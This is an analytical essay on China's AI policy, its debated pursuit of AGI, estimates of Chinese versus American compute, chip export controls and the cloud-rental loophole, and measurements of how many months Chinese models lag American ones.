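Xu calls it a myth that China's huge population gives it an advantage in data, and Sheehan had also resisted the idea. In AI Proem's *Matt Sheehan on China’s AI Policies*, he recalls answering that American companies have decades of well-organised records, while many Chinese businesses have never digitised theirs in the same way. On ChinaTalk in 2023, Sheehan challenged two other common beliefs, about research ties and who makes Chinese rules.

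In March 2023 Sheehan came on ChinaTalk with Hadrien Pouget, a colleague at Carnegie. *AI's Regulatory Future* (Welch and Schneider, 2023) is an edited version of the episode. Sheehan said American and Chinese researchers wrote almost five times as many AI papers together as any other pair of countries. He traced the ties back to the lab Microsoft opened in Beijing in the late 1990s, which trained many of the people who later ran Chinese technology companies. Washington paid little attention until 2017, when China published its national AI plan. American officials then went from dismissing China to assuming it would reach every target it set, and many concluded that cutting the ties would make China fall behind.

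Sheehan thought this would fail because AI researchers put their papers online. Anyone with the skills, chips and data could repeat the work, whether or not they had an American co-author. Schneider objected that the openness might not last, because researchers would stop publishing if another lab offered them four times the salary. Pouget thought it was hard to predict.

Schneider was largely right about the leading American labs, but Chinese labs kept publishing, so American researchers can now learn a good deal from Chinese papers and models. Sheehan's advice about co-authors still holds, but his reason for it is now weaker for the most advanced American work.

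Sheehan returned alone later in 2023 to explain how China makes its AI rules. According to Lawfare's description of the episode, the public, companies, academics and civil society directly influence some of the country's most important regulations. This differs from the common picture, in which the leadership alone decides. Sheehan gave AI Proem a more recent example, a ruling on whether an employer may dismiss a worker because AI can do the job.

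The story began in Wuhan, where the internet company Baidu was introducing driverless taxis. A local taxi company published an open letter complaining that ride-hailing platforms and driverless cars were taking away drivers' livelihoods. A few days later a Baidu taxi hit a pedestrian, apparently without serious injury, and people argued online about whether AI would take their jobs. The incident was small enough that Sheehan missed it at the time.

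Early in 2024 Sheehan asked a group of policy specialists to rank seven risks from AI, and the Chinese participants put the effect on jobs sixth. About a year later some of the same people told him that thinking in China had changed, and a couple of them named Wuhan as the cause. Officials then responded to public anxiety by telling online platforms to tone down videos warning people that they would be left behind if they didn't learn to use AI agents. To address job losses, the labour dispute mediation bodies under the ministry for employment and social security declared that replacing someone with AI is not a lawful reason for dismissal and that employers must take such workers back. State media spread the news.

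So a company's complaint and a public argument reached officials partly through specialists who advise on policy. But the ruling interprets existing labour law and is not a new AI regulation, and the link to Wuhan depends on what a few people told Sheehan. He doesn't know whether the ruling will save many jobs. Grace Shao, who interviewed him, added that only about 30% of Chinese workers do knowledge work, so officials may care more about drivers than about programmers.

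### Is Beijing pursuing AGI?

Sheehan credits Ding with pointing out early that the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a reader of a policy document has to work out which one its drafters meant. The dispute over AGI has a similar problem, because the Chinese term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI, which is AI that can do many different tasks.

In April 2025, ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presented the dispute as a debate between a Believer, who thinks China is racing to build AGI, and a Skeptic. An anonymous author wrote both sides and the verdict, so the debate shows how one person weighed the evidence.

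The Believer's best evidence about the government is a spring 2023 statement in which the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, used the term "AGI". The Skeptic replies that *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, explained the term a couple of months later in the more modest sense. The industry ministry then funded "AGI" projects with data centres of only 1,024 chips, and grouped them with the metaverse.

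Several founders of Chinese labs, including Liang, say plainly that they aim to build AGI. The two characters disagree about why nobody in China had built the huge clusters of chips that American labs were using. The Believer blames the chip export controls. The Skeptic says China had enough chips for several such clusters but had scattered them, because nobody with enough money believed in AGI. The author sides with the Skeptic, most clearly on government policy, and adds that founders, officials and investors in China want different things.

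The Skeptic's main evidence is the "AI+" plan, Beijing's programme for using AI across industries, which appeared in the government's annual work report in 2024 and 2025. Liang had met Premier Li Qiang while officials were preparing the 2025 report, which called for wide use of large AI models and for phones and computers with AI built in. The Skeptic jokes that the plan is "AI + literally anything but AGI". But a government can want AI in its factories and also hope for something much more powerful, and a work report would emphasize the factories either way.

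Some of the Skeptic's case is now out of date. The debate put DeepSeek's value at between $1 billion and $10 billion and treated Chinese investors' caution as a sign of disbelief. Investors have since valued the company at more than $50 billion. For *How China Thinks About AI*, the American journalist Derek Thompson (2026) questioned about a dozen specialists that September and found less certainty than before that China was uninterested in AGI. He cited a leaked transcript from May in which Liang told investors he was committed to building it.

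Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank, told Thompson he was an "outlier" because he thinks Chinese companies are more serious about AGI than most people believe. He said they expect to follow the American labs closely and borrow their solutions to hard safety problems. Xu's writing on DeepSeek supports Chorzempa's view of that one lab, although Xu isn't sure he believes in AGI himself.

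Sheehan was talking about China's political leaders, so he and Chorzempa can both be right. He told Thompson that Xi Jinping sees AI as something that helps a huge number of industries. He said Americans ask with every new result whether AGI is close, while China's leaders look at the evidence "without the conclusion in mind". Thompson's heading for this answer describes AI as one of many technologies China is betting on, but Sheehan put it more strongly, calling AI "far and away" the technology that China's leaders care about most.

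Schneider had said something similar to Mallaby in July. He said the Trump administration hadn't believed AI was anything out of the ordinary until Mythos appeared, and that the Chinese "still don't really believe it" either. His remark that "they" see a normal technology with a lot of growth seems to cover both governments. He and Sheehan differ, though neither has said so to the other. Schneider expects governments to change their minds as the models become more powerful, and said this hadn't happened yet in China. Sheehan doesn't treat Beijing as merely behind. He told Thompson that people worried about AI safety may be right, but that they had long been drawn to that conclusion.

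Sheehan also doubts that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning power that no rival could ever challenge. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has warned that China could use superintelligence to destroy America's cyber and nuclear capabilities. Sheehan replied that specialists in nuclear security find this very hard to accept, though he thinks each country does face pressure not to slow down alone. Schneider's 2025 argument for chip export controls assumed only a fair chance of a large military advantage. This is a much weaker claim than Bessent's, and Sheehan's doubts do not refute it.

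## How far behind China is, by model and by computing power

In July 2026, Schneider told Mallaby on a Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) podcast that Chinese models were five or six months behind. He said the lag had been 18 months when ChatGPT came out, then fell to nine and rose again to 12. Two months before the podcast, he would have said nine to 12. The latest change came with a group of new Chinese models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3. But he also estimated that the rest of the world had 10 or 12 times as much compute as China. Both figures are rough, because they are spoken estimates taken from CFR's machine-made transcript, which carries a warning about errors.

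### Why Schneider cares more about compute

The lag had roughly halved in two months, but chip production changes slowly. Schneider said he could forecast it three to five years ahead with some confidence by counting factories and their tools. He expected chip production in the rest of the world to be 10 to 13 times China's throughout the next five years.

A country can be close behind on models and still serve far fewer people, as an invented example shows. Suppose country A has a million AI chips and country B has 100,000. Each uses 50,000 to train its next model, and B's model matches what A had six months earlier. If one chip can support 20 office workers who use AI all day, A's remaining 950,000 chips can support 19 million workers and B's remaining 50,000 can support one million. B has a tenth of the chips but serves only about a twentieth as many people, because training takes a larger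 share of its supply. B could serve two million if it stopped training, but its models would then fall further behind.

The chip shortage matters much less for light use. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, Nick Corvino estimates that 300 million casual users in China together need the equivalent of only about 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips. One company that uses a trillion tokens a year needs more computing power than tens of millions of these users. China can therefore give almost everyone a chatbot, and the shortage is more likely to hold back firms that want AI to do large amounts of work.

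Mallaby's objection about American clouds still applies. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that the infrastructure behind America's advantage also helps Chinese models spread. Schneider accepted that a lag of only five or six months mattered a lot to American labs selling access to their models, and called compute a ten-year question. He also doubted that China would build many data centres abroad, because its scarce chips are worth more at home.

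Schneider and Mallaby disagreed about security. Schneider said that even if Chinese models were as good as American ones, China's state hackers would have a tenth, or perhaps a hundredth, as many chips to run them on. Mallaby answered that an attacker has to succeed only once, and that no amount of American compute protects people in a shopping mall from a biological weapon. Schneider said he had no good answer on biology. Compute is a good measure of how much AI a country can use, but America's lead in it is less reassuring for harms that need only a few chips.

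### What the ratio counts

Schneider told Mallaby that ChinaTalk had "run the numbers". ChinaTalk published its count in Aqib Zakaria's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, around spring 2026. Zakaria converts every chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its peak speed at eight-bit arithmetic by that of an H100.

| Where China's compute comes from | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
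| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Zakaria compares this with a world total of 20 million from the research group Epoch AI. China then has about a seventh of that, and the ratio is six or seven to one, depending on whether the 20 million already includes all of China's chips. The ratio reaches 10 or 11 to one only if the rented chips are excluded, but Schneider said his figure included cloud computing. He may have been using another count, but by the published one his ratio is at the very edge of the plausible range.

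The comparison is also with the rest of the world, including Europe, Japan and the Gulf. If the United States has half of the 20 million, its own advantage over China is less than four to one. It probably has more than half, but the ratio would still be well below Schneider's.

H100-equivalents are an especially poor unit for Schneider's argument, because he cares most about running models for users. China bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, which do little arithmetic but move data in and out of memory quickly. They count as only 224,000 H100s, although Zakaria says an H20 is arguably better than an H100 for this purpose. On the other hand, nobody outside China knows how well Huawei's chips perform in practice.

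Corvino checked the total by estimating how much computing China's AI needs, and also arrived at 2.8 million H100-equivalents. He and Zakaria compared results only after finishing. Corvino first calculated that China needs at least 558,000 H100-equivalents to train its models and serve its users, allowing for quiet hours and spikes in demand. He then assumed that only 20% of the chips China owns are in use at any moment, since many are in transit, newly installed or in reserve. Assuming 10% instead would give 5.6 million, and 30% would give 1.9 million.

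So the agreement between the two articles is weaker support than it looks. The 20% figure also complicates the argument about scarcity, because if four-fifths of China's chips really are idle, its immediate problem is partly getting them installed and working.

Estimates of smuggling keep rising. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. Even if each chip needs two kilowatts, including cooling, that is 750,000 chips, though the figure probably covers much of 2026.

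Other measures make the gap look smaller or larger. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count over 24 gigawatts of data centre capacity in China and 56 in the United States, a little more than twice as much. But that electricity also runs ordinary servers, and less efficient chips do less computing with the same power. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* puts China's AI buildout at 15–20% of American investment, which means the United States invests five to seven times as much. The gap between single sites can be larger still. According to Cottier (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee.

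### Huawei and Nvidia

*AI Hardware Net Assessment*, ChinaTalk's October 2025 interview with Chris McGuire, is its fullest case that China cannot soon make up the shortage. McGuire, who worked on technology at the National Security Council under President Biden, multiplies the number of chips each side makes by how powerful they are.

McGuire compared the quality of the chips using the companies' own plans. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, was slightly worse on paper than Nvidia's three-year-old H100, and Nvidia's best chip was about four times as powerful. Huawei did not plan to release a better chip until the end of 2027. Nvidia's chip for that year would have 26 times the performance of Huawei's.

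The numbers of chips were less certain. The US Commerce Department said Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips in 2025. Bloomberg reported a figure of 600,000 for 2026, double the previous year, which implied 300,000 for 2025. Nvidia was making about five million. McGuire said American output was approaching 50 times China's, but his own inputs for 2026 give more than 80 times. He calculated that Huawei would need about 200 million chips to equal Nvidia in 2027. Even with generous assumptions about faulty chips, these would take 11 million silicon wafers, compared with the 17 million a year that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC produces for all its customers.

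Schneider raised the usual counterargument that Huawei can make up for weak chips by connecting large numbers of them. McGuire had already assumed that it could do so with no loss, and said the important question was how many such systems Huawei could build. Schneider also asked whether Nvidia's total was the right comparison, since Nvidia sells to the world. McGuire conceded that China might concentrate its chips and support one serious competitor, but thought the rest of its industry would be short of chips.

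One well-supplied lab could keep China close to the best American models even if most Chinese firms lacked chips.

McGuire's ratios are much wider than Schneider's, mainly because they compare a single year's output of two companies, while China's total also includes Nvidia chips that it has bought, smuggled or rented. McGuire's ratios are harder to reconcile with Schneider's forecast that the rest of the world would make only 10 to 13 times as much as China. Schneider told McGuire that he found the argument "very compelling", so this looks more like imprecise wording than a disagreement.

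Epoch AI supports McGuire with a different method, based on high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large amounts. It expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, as Chinese suppliers expand. But by then Nvidia will get nine times as much computing from each gigabyte as Huawei, so Huawei's 2028 output of computing power would be about 1% of Nvidia's.

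### Rented chips and the case for tighter controls

Chinese companies can use chips without owning them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes two legal ways to rent them, from clouds in third countries and from clouds in the United States. There is solid evidence of renting in third countries, but much less information about renting in the United States.

On 16 November 2026, Schneider introduced a *ChinaTalk* episode on new American rules with the estimate that the cloud loophole supplies two-fifths of China's AI compute. The episode's description gives no calculation, but the figure probably comes from Zakaria's count, in which about 37% of the compute is rented. Zakaria calls the rented share "the mother of all uncertainties", and it includes chips in American and European data centres as well as in Southeast Asia.

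Zakaria thought delays over long distances would stop Chinese companies from using rented chips for large training runs. A reader objected in a comment that Chinese limits on sending user data abroad were probably the bigger obstacle. Carnegie's evidence also counts against Zakaria, since Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. If so, the loophole has helped China train models as well as serve users.

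ChinaTalk's case for tighter chip export controls follows from these numbers. Methods and data spread between the two countries much faster than chips do, and China can't make enough chips of its own. McGuire considers chipmaking machines the hardest thing in the world for China to copy. Smuggled and rented chips make up more than half of Zakaria's total, so China is getting around the controls on a large scale, and enforcing them could achieve a lot. Zakaria wants to require cloud companies to identify their customers, partly because Washington otherwise can't tell whether its policy is working.

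CFR, where McGuire now works, calculated that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200s to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. The case for export controls is strongest over the next few years. It is a weaker answer to Ding's worry about what China will build after a decade of controls.

The November rules did part of what ChinaTalk wanted. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents now need a licence for the chips. So do most exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers. If China lost every rented chip, the ratio based on Zakaria's count would rise from six or seven to one to 10 or 11 to one, close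 to Schneider's estimate in July. But the rule is aimed at data centres in third countries, according to BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued it. ChinaTalk warned that the rented computing could move from Malaysia to the suburbs of Washington.

Xu had been on the show a week earlier, with Matt Klein and Peter Harrell. They discussed why a Democratic Congress might write tougher chip controls into law.

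### How many months behind

In the DeepSeek interview of early 2025, Xu guessed that the leading labs in the two countries were perhaps six or nine months apart, which is close to Schneider's figures. Sheehan and Ding have concentrated on policy and adoption, which a lag in months doesn't measure. Ding did write about Chinese language models in 2023, but those models came well before DeepSeek's R1, so his account is now out of date.

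Epoch AI puts the average lag since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to 14. It combines many tests into one score for each model. For each day, it takes the best Chinese score and measures how long ago the best American score was last at or below it. The lag reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model passed GPT-4. Around December 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released in April, so the lag was about eight months. Xu's guess fits this well. Schneider's 18 months is longer than any lag Epoch recorded, though he was right that the lag has gone up as well as down.

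The US government's estimate is also about eight months. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published on 1 May 2026 by the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, released eight months earlier. CAISI's method gives each model i an ability θᵢ and each question j a difficulty δⱼ. The chance of a correct answer is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability matches difficulty. CAISI fitted the abilities and difficulties to results from 35 models on 16 sets of tests.

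DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 Pro matched American models only two months old. The choice of tests explains much of the difference from CAISI's finding. On three mathematics tests, V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100%, which left little room for a gap. On a test of moving software between programming languages, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI had kept that test private, so labs couldn't have trained on its questions. CAISI has a national interest in the answer, but it chose its tests before seeing the results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's scores to check its setup.

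Stanford University's AI Index reports a performance difference of 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models. It uses ratings from Arena, a website where people choose between two anonymous answers. If the ratings are around 1,500, a 2.7% difference is about 40 points, which means people would prefer the American model roughly 56% of the time. Both models can answer many everyday questions well, so their ratings could be close even if they differ greatly on hard tasks.

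### Kimi K3 and the autumn of 2026

Kimi K3 came out on 16 July, about a week before Schneider talked to Mallaby, and its test results varied just as widely. *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 Scores 57 on Intelligence Index* (Cross, 2026) reports that it came within three points of Anthropic's Fable 5 on a general index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. But NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American study, found it "significantly below" the newest leading models at cyberattacks.

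The Decoder reports that K3 scored 32.2% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. The American models took full control of the target system in 20 of 41 tasks, and K3 never did. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the gap between the publicly available versions may be smaller.

Days before, the lag in cyber skills had looked short. Import AI (2026) quotes the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) as finding that two earlier Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, performed like leading closed models released four to seven months before them. In 2025 AISI had measured a lag of six to 10 months. It warned that the newer finding did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the more recent jumps made by Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

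Both findings can be right, because a lag in months measures how long ago American models were at the same level. If American models have improved greatly since then, a Chinese model six months behind can be much weaker.

Heim and Huang's warning about unreleased models applies to the estimates from Epoch and CAISI, which both compare public models. If an American lab keeps a model private for three months, the true lag may be up to three months longer than the measured one. Anthropic, for example, at first gave its Mythos model only to selected users.

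By December, Moonshot had a newer model, K3.1 Pro. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that it matched the level of one closed American model, though not the best one, within 93 days. It was still 11 or 12 points behind the top closed models on the Artificial Analysis index. That gap suggests that their lead has grown since K3's release, if the index itself has not changed.

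Parekh (2026) wrote in the newsletter *AI* in late November that the American lead was growing from between three and six months to nine. He linked this to new American limits on chips, rented computing and distillation. He does not explain how he arrived at nine months, and rules that took effect in mid-November can hardly have weakened models that labs had been training for months. If the lag has grown since July, newer American models are a likelier cause.
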